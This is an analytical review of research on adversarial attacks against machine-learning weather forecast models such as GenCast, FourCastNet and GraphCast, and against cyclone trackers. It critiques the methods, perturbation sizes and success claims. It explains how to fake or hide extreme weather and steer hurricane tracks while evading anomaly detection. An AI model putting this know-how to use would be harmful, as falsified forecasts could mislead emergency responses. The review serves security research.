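The weather itself could also produce such a trend. Heavy rain is more common in the tropics, which would make it easier to fabricate there under a single worldwide threshold. Temperature should show the opposite pattern, because it naturally varies more at high latitudes. The published trend is an average over all three variables, so it cannot be used to separate these explanations.

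### How large the perturbations were

According to the abstract, the attack changes less than 0.1% of the measurements. Drawing on this, Mahendran and colleagues write in their white paper that the attack needs access to very few measurements. In the experiments, however, the budget limits only the average size of the changes, so the attack can alter all of the roughly 11 million input values. The abstract's figure seems to come from the noise level of about 0.08% needed for extreme wind and heat, which measures the size of the changes rather than their number.

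An attacker who actually controlled only 0.1% of the inputs would face a much harder task. If those inputs were chosen at random, then in the linear approximation the attacker would have a thousandth of the gradient's squared length to work with, and each altered value would have to change 1,000 times as much for the same effect. The task would be easier if the attacker controlled the most influential 0.1%, but the paper tests neither case.

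The meaning of 0.25% is also unclear. Imgrund and colleagues write that they limit "the increase in noise" to 0.25% of the standard deviation of the background error. This could mean that the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.25% of the background error's. It could also mean that the total noise rises by 0.25%, which allows a much larger perturbation, because the variances of independent errors add:

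σ²_total = σ²_b + ε²

If the added noise, with standard deviation ε, raises the total standard deviation 0.25% above the background error's standard deviation σ_b, then ε² = (1.0025² − 1)σ²_b ≈ 0.005σ²_b, and ε is about 7% of σ_b. If 0.25% is instead the rise in total variance, ε is 5% of σ_b. The table shows this percentage under each reading.

| Stated noise level | Size of the added noise | Rise in total variance | Rise in total standard deviation |
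|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.05% | 2.2% | 3.2% |
| 0.08% | 0.08% | 2.8% | 4.0% |
| 0.25% | 0.25% | 5.0% | 7.1% |

Several details in the published work support interpreting the increase as a rise in total noise. The horizontal axis of the graphs is labelled "Increase in noise" and runs from ±0.0% to +0.25%. In the talk accompanying the paper, Imgrund and colleagues added the attacker's variance to the natural variance, as in the formula above.

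The paper's detection test, which checks whether the variance of the input is higher than it should be, gives stronger evidence. With 5.5 million values in a state, chance alone moves the measured variance by about 0.06%. Adding noise at only 0.25% of the background error would raise the variance by 0.0006%, a hundredth of that, so the test would flag attacked states no more often than clean ones. Yet it detected 45.85% of DP-Attacker's temperature attacks, which reached the threshold at an average level below 0.25%. A high rate of false alarms cannot explain this, because the same test flagged only 0.20% of the new method's rain attacks.

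The detection figures therefore make sense only if the percentages measure a rise in total noise. Some doubt remains, because the paper may use one convention for the attack and another for the test, and it never states the limits in degrees or metres per second. But the perturbations most likely had standard deviations of up to 5% or 7% of the background error's, and 7% is 28 times the limit under the literal reading.

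The difference affects how strange the results look. Suppose the background error in the wind is 1 m/s. A perturbation of 0.0025 m/s would have to double 13 or 14 times in two days to reach 30.7 m/s, while one of 0.07 m/s would have to double about nine times. Since the budget limits an average over the globe, the attack could also concentrate its changes in 1% of the grid points and make them ten times as large there. Starting from 0.7 m/s, five or six doublings are enough, or one about every nine hours. That is still much faster than ordinary forecast errors grow, but it doesn't require a network with implausibly large derivatives. The changes near the target may therefore have been larger than the global average.

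Imgrund and colleagues estimated the background error by comparing 12-hour GenCast forecasts with the ERA5 states for the same times. Their description suggests that they used single ensemble members. Price and colleagues found GenCast's ensemble to be well calibrated, and in such an ensemble a single member has about 1.4 times the error of the average of a large ensemble. If the estimate does use single members, it is rather generous, and the budget is larger than one based on the best available short forecast.

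### Hiding real events

Forecasters can check a false storm against other models, but they have no reason to check for a storm that is missing from the forecast. Imgrund and colleagues tried to hide or move three historical events, each time using the full perturbation budget two and a half days before the peak. In these attacks, the loss covered a region or a pair of places instead of a single grid point.

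Cyclone Amphan struck India and Bangladesh in May 2020, and the unaltered GenCast forecast correctly showed heavy rain over the coast. The attack minimised forecast rainfall in a rectangle around the area, and the altered forecast showed no rain there. The intermediate steps looked plausible, with the storm dropping its rain over the sea and weakening before it reached land. A forecaster who checked only whether the sequence made sense might have accepted it.

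The attack on the forecast of the record-breaking 2006 European heat wave was less convincing. It targeted only the eastern part of the heat wave, but the extreme temperatures disappeared from neighbouring areas too. Around the North Sea, the altered forecast showed summer temperatures of only 5 to 10 °C at the height of the heat wave. Imgrund and colleagues call these temperatures unnatural and suggest that an attacker could aim for a chosen temperature instead of the lowest possible one, though they did not test this. The altered forecast is another sign that the network can respond in ways the atmosphere would not.

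For Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the researchers chose a loss that favoured less wind at the real landfall site near New Orleans and more wind at another place on the coast. The predicted track moved to the second site. They traced the storm by its lowest sea-level pressure, which was not part of the loss, so the attack moved the storm's low-pressure centre as well as its winds. On a one-degree grid, points near New Orleans are about 100 km apart, which is too coarse to show a hurricane's eye or place its landfall precisely.

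These are three selected cases, and the paper gives no success rate for hiding events in general. According to Price and colleagues, GenCast was trained on data from 1979 to 2018, which include both Katrina and the heat wave, so it could respond differently to a new storm. Amphan, the only one of the three from outside the training years, was also the most convincing result. The main experiment avoids this problem because the weather states for its 100 places come from 2022.

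### Ensembles, resolution and lead time

Price and colleagues evaluated GenCast with 50 ensemble members, ten times as many as in the attack experiments. Ensemble size matters because people act on probabilities as well as on the median forecast. Price and colleagues give the example of a heat wave for which preparation costs a twentieth of the loss it would prevent. Preparing is then worthwhile once the probability exceeds 5%, which means at least three of the 50 members. An attacker who wants to cause a false alarm would need to change only those three, so judging an attack by the median of five forecasts is stricter than necessary.

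The ensemble median is too easy a test of whether an attack has hidden an event. In another of their examples, preparing for a cyclone costs a hundredth of the possible loss, so preparing is justified even if only one of 50 members shows a landfall. The attacker would have to remove the storm from every member. The paper does not report how many members still showed Amphan's rain or Katrina's original landfall.

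Price and colleagues also started their ensemble members from slightly different initial conditions, whereas Imgrund and colleagues mention only GenCast's internal random noise as a source of spread. In the linear approximation, the effect of varying the initial conditions would add to that of the attack without cancelling it. With larger perturbations, this variation could change the model's response, but measuring by how much would require a test.

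The full GenCast model has a 0.25-degree grid with about 16 times as many points, so computing each gradient would take far more memory. More inputs should in principle make attacks easier, but the finer model also represents storms differently and could be more or less sensitive. Froelich and Engelke have steered cyclone tracks in GraphCast at this resolution, but GraphCast uses no random noise, and attacking it doesn't require the kind of approximation used here.

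GenCast forecasts run to 15 days, but the attacks targeted forecasts at most two and a half days ahead. Over a longer period, a perturbation has more time to grow, but the ensemble members also drift further apart, which makes it harder to push most of them towards the same storm. Imgrund and colleagues claim on their conference poster that one satellite can "reliably control any aspect of the weather forecast", which goes well beyond the results for three surface variables at two days.

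Each experiment also covers only a single forecast. A weather service issues a new one every few hours, so an attacker might have to keep manipulating the forecasts until someone acted on them.

The experiments also gave the attacker the exact weather states to be altered, whereas a real attacker would have to compute the perturbation before those states existed. Imgrund and colleagues suggest using GenCast's own forecast from the two preceding states. That forecast would be wrong by at least the background error, which is 14 or more times as large as the perturbation even on the 7% reading. The attacker would therefore compute the gradient for a slightly different atmosphere from the one under attack, and the paper does not measure how much of the effect would remain.

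All of these results concern one model, GenCast. The paper calls it the leading AI system, but by June 2025 it was already the baseline for FGN, a newer Google model introduced in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025).

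## The attack experiments on FourCastNet and a regional model

The main GenCast experiments raised one value at one place, without regard to the rest of the map. Deng et al. and Arif et al. have tried to control the forecast over the whole map.

The two groups attacked different versions of FourCastNet. Arif and colleagues used the full model, with 20 variables on a 0.25-degree grid. Deng and colleagues retrained the network to forecast a single variable on a 5.625-degree grid, where neighbouring points are about 625 km apart at the equator. They also attacked CLCRN, a graph network they ran on North American data.

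The earlier attacks on wind-power forecasts, from 2023 and 2024, were also designed to push the forecasts toward chosen values, but they mostly did not account for how the weather at one place relates to the weather nearby.

### Putting the change into fine detail

Deng and colleagues give the example of an attacker who would profit from a false forecast of heavy rain in a farming region. When they used an older method to fake such a forecast for Iowa, the method also noticeably changed other parts of the input map. They designed their own method, FABLE, to avoid this by putting most of the change into fine detail.

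The input is a series of maps of one variable at successive times. FABLE applies a Haar wavelet transform, which rewrites neighbouring values as averages and differences. In three dimensions, it works on blocks of eight values, from two times, two rows and two columns of the grid. Suppose the temperature in one block is 10 °C at the two northern points and 12 °C at the two southern points, and all four points are 1 °C warmer at the next time. The transform gives eight coefficients:

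- The sum of all eight values, divided by √8, is 92/√8 = 32.5. This is the smooth part.
- The later values minus the earlier ones give 4/√8 = 1.4.
- The southern values minus the northern ones give 8/√8 = 2.8.
- The east-west difference and the four combinations of differences are all zero.

These coefficients are enough to rebuild the original temperatures. Increasing the smooth coefficient by 1 raises all eight temperatures by 1/√8, or 0.35 °C. Increasing the finest coefficient by 1 raises four of them by 0.35 °C and lowers the other four by the same amount, in a three-dimensional chessboard pattern, so the block's average stays the same. Both changes have the same Euclidean length.

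FABLE searches for altered coefficients C′ that minimise

RMSE( g(X′), Y′ ) + λ Σ ω_f ‖C′_f − C_f‖², subject to |X′ − X| ≤ ε at every point

Here X′ is the input rebuilt from C′, Y′ is the target, RMSE is the root-mean-square error, and f runs over the eight types of coefficient. The weights ω_f are larger for smooth coefficients, so changes to those are penalized more heavily. The constant λ sets the importance of keeping the changes small relative to hitting the target. If all the weights were equal, the second term would be proportional to the squared length of the perturbation, because the Haar transform preserves length. The wavelets therefore affect the penalty only through the differences between the weights.

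The search uses Adam. After each step, it clips the input back into the allowed range:

X′ ← min( X + ε, max( X − ε, X′ ) )

The paper is inconsistent about the smooth coefficients. Its formula lets the attack change them but penalizes the changes, while its discussion of computing time says FABLE is fast because it leaves them out. If FABLE did leave them out, it could warm or cool a whole block only through the clipping.

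### What counts as success

The target Y′ is the model's own forecast with new values at the chosen places and times. Deng and colleagues judge an attack on three criteria.

Faithfulness has two parts. The error inside the target is the absolute difference between the forecast and the target values, summed over the forecast steps. The error outside the target is the same sum over all the places that should not have changed. It covers over a thousand grid points, so it is usually larger even when the forecast at each point has barely changed.

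Closeness is the average absolute change to the input.

Realism is the hardest to define. Deng and colleagues measure it with autocorrelation, which is how closely values resemble others nearby in space or time. For space they use Moran's I. To calculate it for a map, they multiply the departures of each pair of points from the map's average, add up the products with more weight on closer pairs, and scale the total by the map's variance. A map with broad warm and cold regions scores high, and random speckle scores near zero. The realism error is the average difference in Moran's I between the original and altered maps. A second error compares the autocorrelation of each place's time series in the same way.

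These are weak tests of whether a weather map is believable. Moran's I summarises a map in one number, and very different maps can have the same value. A small enough perturbation also hardly changes that value, whatever the perturbation's shape, so an attack that scores well on closeness tends to score well on realism too. On ERA5 temperature, the six methods indeed rank in nearly the same order by closeness as by spatial realism.

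### The two theorems

Deng and colleagues support their preference for fine detail with two theorems about a single time series.

The first result assumes that the fine coefficients are no larger in total than the smooth ones, which is true of most weather data, and that the attacker may change any coefficient by up to the same amount. The theorem then states that the largest possible change in autocorrelation, summed over all time lags, is at least as great when the attacker changes the smooth coefficients as when they change the fine ones. This is plausible because autocorrelation is a sum of products of values at different times, and if the series is smooth, the ups and downs of a fine-scale change mostly cancel in those products.

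However, the proof has a gap because it treats its upper bound on the change in each case as the largest change that can actually happen. At odd lags, reaching the bound would require both |a + b| and |a − b| to equal |a| + |b|, where a is a smooth coefficient and b a fine one, and this is impossible unless one of them is zero. The proof therefore shows that one bound is higher than the other, but not which actual maximum is larger.

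The second theorem states that a larger change to the coefficients produces a larger change to the series, which is true because the transform preserves length. The theorem is a reason to favour fine detail only if an attack would otherwise change the smooth coefficients by more. Deng and colleagues rely on their experimental observations for that condition.

Neither theorem covers the forecast. In a separate test on 96 North American inputs, Deng and colleagues moved the perturbation step by step from fine detail towards smooth patterns. As they did, the forecast came closer to the target, both inside and outside the chosen places, but closeness and realism got worse. An attacker who hides the change in fine detail therefore has somewhat less control over the forecast.

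### FABLE against older attacks

The North American data are daily values at 1,320 points on a one-degree grid. Deng and colleagues used them to build 960 test cases each for air temperature and surface pressure, which they used to attack CLCRN. To attack the retrained FourCastNet, they took 2,048 points covering the globe from ERA5 and built 600 cases each for air temperature and incoming solar radiation.

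They compared FABLE with random noise, FGSM and three more recent attacks, which they had to adapt because none was designed for this kind of target:

- ALA, from research on renewable energy forecasts, uses Adam to adjust the input directly.
- TAAOWPF, from research on wind power, takes repeated FGSM steps, so it is a form of projected gradient descent.
- STPGD, from research on traffic forecasts, does the same but changes only the places where the gradient matters most.

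In these experiments, STPGD still changed three-quarters of the points in each grid (990 of 1,320 for North America and 1,536 of 2,048 for the globe). Deng and colleagues chose these numbers to keep the attack accurate. An attacker who controlled only a few weather stations would be much more restricted.

The table gives the temperature results from the first version of the paper. All values are in standard deviations of the data, and lower is better.

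| Method | N. America: error inside | Error outside | Average change to input | ERA5: error inside | Error outside | Average change to input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FABLE | 0.38 | 2.9 | 0.0072 | 3.60 | 17.8 | 0.0077 |
| ALA | 0.35 | 2.4 | 0.0156 | 0.62 | 19.3 | 0.0178 |
| TAAOWPF | 0.39 | 9.7 | 0.0351 | 0.69 | 40.7 | 0.0205 |
| STPGD | 0.44 | 7.9 | 0.0289 | 4.92 | 48.5 | 0.0199 |
| FGSM | 0.75 | 1,355 | 0.0993 | 22.1 | 3,520 | 0.0999 |
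| Random noise | 2.21 | 288 | 0.0623 | 37.8 | 6,236 | 0.1709 |

Gradients help the attack. On ERA5 temperature, the random noise was 22 times as large as FABLE's perturbation but still left ten times as much error inside the target. FGSM also did badly because it takes a single large step and disturbs the forecast everywhere.

FABLE made the smallest changes to the input in all four data sets. It also had the best realism scores, except that STPGD better preserved the time patterns of solar radiation. On North American temperature, FABLE came close to ALA's accuracy with less than half the change to the input.

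On ERA5 temperature, FABLE's error inside the target was nearly six times ALA's, and it is still about five times as large in the revised version of the paper (3.05 against 0.63). Deng and colleagues correctly describe FABLE as consistently second or third in faithfulness, but here it is a distant third. Random noise can't steer a forecast, so its error of 37.8 gives a rough idea of how much change the target required. By that measure, FABLE missed about a tenth of the required change and ALA less than a fiftieth.

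The likely reason is the penalty, whose weights Deng and colleagues chose by trial and error on North American temperature and reused for the other data sets. They conclude that FABLE works without further tuning, which is hard to reconcile with the ERA5 result.

The penalty has a large effect even on the data used for tuning. In the revised paper's tests on North American temperature, switching it off more than doubled both the average change, from 0.0135 to 0.0301, and the error in spatial realism. Making the penalty a thousand times stronger than the chosen setting cut the average change to 0.0004 but raised the error inside the target from 0.39 to 2.05, about as bad as random noise. Replacing the Haar wavelet with any of three smoother ones made little difference. FABLE's advantage in stealth may therefore come largely from having a size penalty at all. This could be tested by giving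 ALA an ordinary penalty on the length of its perturbation, which is what FABLE's penalty becomes when the weights are equal.

The standard deviation of temperature in ERA5 is 21.05 K, so ALA changed the input by 0.37 K on average and FABLE by 0.16 K. Few forecasters would notice either change, although an anomaly detector caught ALA's inputs more often than FABLE's in a test on the North American data.

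### A loose cap and a small model

Deng and colleagues set the cap ε at 2.5 standard deviations, which is 53 K for ERA5 temperature. A cap this large barely limits the perturbation, so it stays small almost entirely because of the penalty. The closeness score is an average, so a few points could still have moved by many degrees.

(FGSM seems to have had a tighter limit. It changes every value by the same amount, and an average of 0.0999 implies a step of 0.1.)

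The retrained FourCastNet is also a poor stand-in for the original. It takes 2,048 values for each input time, while Pathak and colleagues' model takes about 21 million. In the linear estimate, a chosen perturbation is therefore about 45 times as effective as random noise on one coarse map and about 4,600 times as effective on the full model. By this estimate, the full model should be easier to attack, though the two networks may also differ in how they respond to fine detail.

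With only one variable, nobody can check whether the altered temperature fits the wind and pressure. Deng and colleagues say this consistency is a key challenge in extending FABLE to several variables.

Solar radiation is a strange choice of target. The ERA5 variable used in the attack is the sunlight arriving at the top of the atmosphere, which depends on the date, time and latitude but not on the weather, so anyone could detect a false forecast with an astronomical formula.

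Because the models are small, running FABLE for 500 steps on a batch of ERA5 temperature cases took under two minutes on one GPU.

### WAAPO's masks and penalties

Arif and colleagues published their attack, WAAPO, in December 2025. It starts from FourCastNet's full input and limits the perturbation with two masks. One selects the variables that the attacker may change, which the paper calls channels. The other selects the region. After each step of the search, the method sets the perturbation to zero outside them:

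δₙ ← M ⊙ δₙ if variable n is in the chosen set C, and δₙ ← 0 otherwise

M is a map with 1 inside the region and 0 outside, and ⊙ multiplies it with the perturbation point by point. The attack minimises

‖g(X + δ) − Y′‖² + Σ λ max( 0, ‖Zₜ,ₙ‖∞ − εₙ ) + Σ λ max( 0, TV(Zₜ,ₙ) − τₙ )

where Zₜ,ₙ is the map of variable n at step t, starting with the altered initial condition. The sums run over all variables and all steps before the last.

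The second term penalises values outside a permitted range, and the third penalises roughness, measured by total variation (TV), the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring points. The row 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 3, while 0, 0.5, 1, 1 has a total variation of 1. Arif and colleagues set the range limit εₙ from the largest value of each variable over a five-day forecast, and the roughness limit τₙ from the average roughness over the same period.

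Both penalties apply to the weather maps and not to the perturbation itself, so WAAPO has no perturbation budget. The range limit is also a single number for the whole globe. A temperature that is normal in Antarctica would pass even if the attack put it in Brazil. (The limits printed in the appendix are below 0.00001 for 19 of the 20 variables. Normalised weather maps reach values of several standard deviations, so these are presumably misprints. If they were real, the penalty would apply all the time.)

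The search ran for 1,000 iterations of Adam. When Arif and colleagues first restricted it to one variable, the gradients became so large that the search did not converge. They fixed this by limiting the length of the gradient and adjusting the step size during the run.

### Making tomorrow look like day five

Arif and colleagues began with an attack that had no masks or penalties and could change all 20 variables everywhere. They took the first weather state in their 2018 data and tried to make the 24-hour forecast match the state at 120 hours. Maps show that the temperature forecast was closer to the 120-hour target than to the true temperature at 24 hours. The paper gives no average error for either comparison.

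They conclude that weather models are "inherently non-robust to arbitrary perturbations". But this experiment would succeed even against a perfect model. With no limit on the perturbation's size, the attacker can replace the initial condition with the real weather at hour 96. A perfect 24-hour forecast from there gives exactly the state at hour 120. The attack would reveal a weakness in FourCastNet only if it reached the target with a much smaller change, and the paper does not report how large the unrestricted perturbation was.

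The target was also fairly close to begin with. Hours 24 and 120 fall at the same time of day in the same week, so they already shared the warm tropics, the cold poles and the difference between day and night, and the attack only had to produce four days of weather changes.

In the next experiment, WAAPO could change only the temperature two metres above the ground. Arif and colleagues report that the resulting temperature forecast was notably similar to the one from the unrestricted attack. They consider it an advantage that the initial wind and pressure stayed the same, because fewer variables show signs of tampering. But a forecaster might find the tampering easier to notice, because changing a single variable makes mismatches more likely. For example, air near the ground may be much warmer or colder than the unchanged air just above it, or its temperature may not fit the pressure.

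### The South American patch

The last attack changed the temperature only in a rectangle around South America. The published coordinates make sense only if the first number is longitude, which puts the rectangle between 85° W and 35° W and between 15° N and 60° S. This is a large area for a "localised" attack. It holds 200 × 300 = 60,000 grid points and covers about 8% of the Earth's surface, more than twice the area of the continent.

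The forecast changed inside the rectangle and stayed about the same outside it. The perturbation was a coarse, clearly visible patch without the roughness penalty and more diffuse with it.

However, the temperatures inside the rectangle still did not resemble the target. Arif and colleagues suggest that the model mixes information from different places, which would dilute a local change. That may be part of the explanation, since FourCastNet's Fourier transform links every part of the map to every other. Real air doesn't travel far enough to explain it, because a 10 m/s wind carries air less than 900 km in a day and the rectangle is over 5,000 km wide at the equator.

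The loss may also have limited the attack. As printed, it compares all 20 variables over the whole globe with the target, although the attacker controls only one variable at 6% of the grid points. A change that brings the temperature over Brazil closer to the target could move the forecast wind or humidity there further from it, and the search would then make a smaller change. Measuring the error only for temperature inside the rectangle would be a fairer test of how much a local attack can achieve.

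### Are the perturbations smaller than random noise?

Pathak and colleagues had found that FourCastNet's average forecast hardly changed when they added random noise of 0.3 standard deviations to its input. Arif and colleagues use that noise as a yardstick. They divide the length of their perturbation by the length of the noise:

ratio = ‖δ‖ / ( 0.3 × √(721 × 1,440 × 20) )

The ratio was 0.565 for the attack on a single variable and 0.105 for the South American patch. The paper concludes that WAAPO's perturbations are smaller than random noise but have a much larger effect.

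The comparison is misleading because the noise covers all 20 variables at every grid point, while the attacks cover only some of these values. The length of a perturbation depends on how many values it changes and how much it changes each one. To find the typical change where the attack acted, we have to divide by the number of values it could alter.

For the single-variable attack, that is one-twentieth of the input. The root-mean-square change to the temperature is

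0.565 × 0.3 × √20 = 0.76 standard deviations

For the patch, it is one variable at 60,000 of the 1,038,240 grid points:

0.105 × 0.3 × √(20 × 1,038,240 / 60,000) = 0.59 standard deviations

Both are larger than the noise, by factors of 2.5 and 2.

The result for the patch depends on which variables the attack could change. If it changed all 20, the typical change would be only 0.13 standard deviations, and the claim would hold. But the paper describes "localized temperature perturbations" over South America and lists two-metre temperature as the variable chosen for such experiments. The paper is clear about which variable the single-variable attack changed.

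These changes are very large. Assuming the standard deviation of 21 K from the coarser ERA5 data, the single-variable attack altered the temperature by about 16 K and the patch attack by about 12 K. The noise amounts to about 6 K. Temperatures on two days in the same week usually differ by only a few kelvin when averaged over the globe. Replacing the temperature map with the real one from four days later would probably have changed the input much less than WAAPO did.

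The experiments show that someone who can change surface temperatures across the planet in FourCastNet's input can also change its temperature forecast for the next day. That would be true of any model that uses its input, so the experiments don't show that FourCastNet is vulnerable to small perturbations. The ratios also don't measure how much the choice of pattern mattered. To measure that, Arif and colleagues would need to compare WAAPO with random changes to the same variable, in the same region, with the same size and smoothness.

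### What "small" means in the two papers

Both papers describe their perturbations as hard to notice, but the sizes are very different.

| Attack | Limit on the perturbation | Size in standard deviations | Size in kelvin |
|---|---|---|---|
| FABLE, ERA5 temperature | 2.5 at any point, plus a penalty | 0.0077 (average) | 0.16 |
| WAAPO, one variable | None | 0.76 (root mean square) | 16 |
| WAAPO, South American patch | None | 0.59 (root mean square) | 12 |

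The gap of nearly a hundredfold is partly due to how each paper measures the size of its changes. A root mean square gives more weight to large changes than a plain average does. If FABLE had put all its changes into 1% of the values, its root mean square would be ten times its average, or about 1.6 K, which is still a tenth of WAAPO's change.

It would be better to measure both in units of background error, which would show whether a change could pass for an ordinary error. If the background error in temperature is 1 K, FABLE's average change is well within it and WAAPO's is 12 to 16 times the background error. The GenCast attack probably stayed at or below 7% of the background error.

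The two groups also disagree about what makes a change look natural. Deng and colleagues hide the change in differences between neighbouring points, while Arif and colleagues penalise those differences because spiky data look corrupt. The disagreement comes partly from their grids. On the coarse grid, a pattern that alternates from one point to the next has highs and lows about 625 km apart, a plausible distance between real weather systems. On FourCastNet's full grid, the distance would be 28 km and the pattern would look like an instrument fault.

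## Attacks on forecasts of tropical cyclone tracks

People who use a hurricane forecast mostly look at the storm's track, but a weather model does not output one. A separate program, called a tracker, finds the storm in the forecast maps at each step and joins the positions into a track. An attacker who wants to move the track needs to know how it depends on the maps, but trackers usually have no useful derivatives.

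### Where the gradient breaks

The simplest tracker places the storm at the grid point with the lowest sea-level pressure at each time step, as *Weakly-Constrained 4D Var for Downscaling with Uncertainty using Data-Driven Surrogate Models* (2025) does for Hurricane Michael. If the pressure is 990.0 hPa at point A and 990.4 hPa at its neighbour B, raising the pressure at A by 0.1 hPa leaves the storm at A, but raising it by 0.5 hPa makes the storm jump to B. The derivative of the storm's position with respect to pressure is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it does not exist, so gradient descent cannot use it to find a perturbation that moves the storm.

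Other trackers also apply yes-or-no conditions. According to *FuXi-Extreme* (2023), ECMWF's tracker estimates the storm's next position, checks the pressure minima within 445 km of it, and stops if none qualifies. A small change in the forecast at one step can therefore delete the rest of the track.

TempestExtremes, an open-source tracker, accepts a pressure minimum as a possible cyclone if it meets three conditions:

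- There is no deeper minimum within 6 degrees.
- The pressure rises by at least 2 hPa on all sides within 5.5 degrees.
- The air above is warm, which shows up as a local peak of at least 6 m in the thickness of the layer between 500 and 300 hPa.

It then links the accepted points into tracks that last at least 54 hours and have winds of at least 10 m/s at ten or more steps.

Trackers can also give different results for the same weather. *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (2023) notes that TempestExtremes tends to find very different numbers of cyclones at different resolutions, and that it needed new settings for a 1.4-degree grid.

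### Steering a storm without a tracker

An attacker can avoid the tracker by optimising a differentiable quantity that changes when the storm moves. Imgrund and colleagues used the wind at two places to move the forecast track of Hurricane Katrina. Pu and colleagues maximised the difference in wind, temperature and pressure within a 10-degree box around the typhoon's expected position on day five. That difference grows when the storm leaves the box in any direction, so an attacker can't use this method to choose the storm's destination.

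Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, did choose one. They wanted Hurricane Fiona, which reached Nova Scotia in 2022, to strike the US East Coast as Hurricane Sandy had in 2012. They used NeuralGCM, a model that solves the equations of motion and adds learned corrections, and minimised

J = (h − g)² + αᵢ · (mean squared change to the initial condition) + αₜ · (mean squared change during the first hour)

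Here h is the 48-hour forecast of the height of the 1000 hPa pressure surface at one grid point near Sandy's landfall. The target g was −1,000 m, which corresponds to an extremely deep storm. The last term suppresses noise that otherwise built up in the initial condition during the search.

The forecast storm reached the target within the first 100 to 200 of the attack's 1,000 iterations, and the remaining iterations deepened it to 919 hPa. Sandy's lowest pressure was 940 hPa, and the unaltered forecast placed the storm near Nova Scotia at 976 hPa. None of 1,000 forecasts from randomly perturbed temperatures came close to the altered forecast in position or strength. The same settings produced storms deeper than Sandy from four other hurricanes.

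Most of the effect came from the weather around Fiona. Changing only the surroundings produced a 954 hPa storm, while changing only the hurricane mainly delayed its movement north. Hakim and Agrawal caution that their 2.8-degree grid can't resolve a hurricane's core, which may exaggerate the importance of the surroundings. Pu and colleagues used a much finer grid and found that Typhoon Chanhom's track was most sensitive to changes near its core, while the tracks of Maysak and Chanthu were most sensitive to changes further away.

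### Training a network to imitate the tracker

In *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models*, Deng, Santos and colleagues (2025), who also developed FABLE, instead trained a neural network to imitate TempestExtremes and used the network's gradients for the attack. They tested this method, Cyc-Attack, on forecasts from the one-degree version of GraphCast.

The surrogate for the tracker, TempestExtremes, is DeepLabV3+, a network designed to mark objects in images. It uses the same four fields as the tracker: sea-level pressure, wind speed at 10 metres, layer thickness and ground elevation. For each grid point, it estimates the probability that the tracker would place a cyclone there.

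Cyclones are so rare that this is hard to learn. The test maps held 578 cyclone points among 41.7 million, so a network that never reported a cyclone would be right more than 99.99% of the time. Deng and colleagues therefore used a loss that gives little weight to points the network already gets right:

−[ (1 − p)² z log p + p² (1 − z) log(1 − p) ]

Here z is the correct label and p is the predicted probability. A true cyclone point gets a weight of 0.81 if the network gives it a probability of 0.1, but only 0.01 if the probability is 0.9.

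With this loss alone, the surrogate found 99% of the real cyclones but also marked false ones across the map, at 0.67% of the other points, or about 400 per map. Deng and colleagues then enlarged each cyclone point in the training data into a small disc, with labels that decrease from 1 at the centre. With a radius of two grid points, the surrogate found 81% of the cyclones and wrongly marked about 12 points per map. Most of those are probably harmless points around a real cyclone, because a disc of that radius covers 12 points besides its centre and the average map held about one cyclone.

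### Moving the track

For each test, Deng and colleagues drew a false track that starts where the real one does and covers the same distance at each step, but gradually turns away. The attack then changes the forecast maps Y′ until the surrogate sees cyclones along the false track:

Y′ ← clip( Y′ − η · w · sign(∂L/∂Y′) ), with w = exp( −d² / 2σ² )

L is the loss, η is the step size and d is the distance to the nearest point of the false track. The weight w makes the steps smaller as d grows, and a penalty in the loss discourages changes far from the false track. Without these limits, the tracker could join stray cyclone points into zigzags or extra storms. Wider discs around the target points also made the tracks zigzag, so the attack used a radius of one.

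Deng and colleagues correct separately for the surrogate's false detections. If the surrogate already detects a cyclone at a target point where TempestExtremes detects none, the loss there is close to zero and the attack would do nothing at that point. They therefore identify such points in advance and remove the factor that reduces their weight.

These experiments perturb GraphCast's output, not its input. They test whether someone who tampers with a finished forecast can fool the tracker, so they do not measure GraphCast's own sensitivity. Such tampering is conceivable because, as Deng and colleagues point out, the organisation that uses a forecast often did not produce it. But an attacker with that access may not need gradients. The rules TempestExtremes follows are published, so the attacker could cut the storm out of the maps and paste it along another path. Deng and colleagues do not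 include this method in their comparison.

### Success and false alarms

The table gives results from the paper's first version for three-day forecasts and for 9.5-day forecasts of ten major storms. ALA and TAAOWPF are two of the attacks that the group had compared with FABLE, and AOWF uses the shrinking steps of the GenCast attack. All the attacks used the same surrogate. A track counts as on target if at least half the points of the false track lie within about 2 degrees of it, and as a false alarm if none do. The average change is in standard deviations.

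| Method | 3 days: on target | False alarms | Average change | 9.5 days: on target | False alarms | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc-Attack | 55.7% | 5.4% | 0.0003 | 75.0% | 8.3% | 0.0002 |
| ALA | 32.0% | 13.9% | 0.0459 | 22.2% | 59.3% | 0.0466 |
| AOWF | 29.8% | 15.3% | 0.0449 | 10.0% | 70.0% | 0.0499 |
| TAAOWPF | 10.4% | 59.9% | 0.1752 | 2.1% | 88.0% | 0.1948 |
| Cyc-Attack without discs | 28.0% | 9.3% | 0.0003 | 50.0% | 20.8% | 0.0002 |
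| Cyc-Attack without distance weights | 10.4% | 59.9% | 0.1752 | 2.7% | 89.0% | 0.2168 |

Cyc-Attack clearly did best, and both the discs and the distance weights contributed. (On the three-day forecasts, the version without distance weights has exactly the same figures as TAAOWPF, which may be a copying error.)

The success rates look like shares of all the tracks that TempestExtremes found in the altered forecasts, and are probably not shares of the attempted attacks. For the ten storms, TAAOWPF's printed rates of 0.0211 and 0.8802 match 3/142 and 125/142, and ALA's match 6/27 and 16/27. The denominator would be the same for every method if the rates were shares of the attempted attacks. If they are shares of all the tracks found, a method that creates many spurious storms also gets a lower success rate.

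Deng and colleagues also limited the three-day test to the 149 of 285 forecasts in which TempestExtremes found a track before any attack. A three-day forecast has only 12 steps, so a storm whose wind falls below 10 m/s at three of them gets no track.

Some local changes are large even though the average change is tiny. An average of 0.0003 over a map of 64,800 points adds up to about 19 standard deviations, enough to change four points by nearly five each. The limit on any single change was 10 standard deviations, which 1,000 steps of 0.01 could never exceed. When Deng and colleagues lowered the limit to 5, the success rate on the ten storms fell from 75% to 46%, so some of the original changes must have been larger than 5. At a limit of 0.3, the success rate was 14%. Deng and colleagues describe the changes as "subtle and imperceptible", which is hard to accept because three standard anomaly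 detectors each caught 84% to 87% of the maps altered under the original limit.

### From the forecast back to the input

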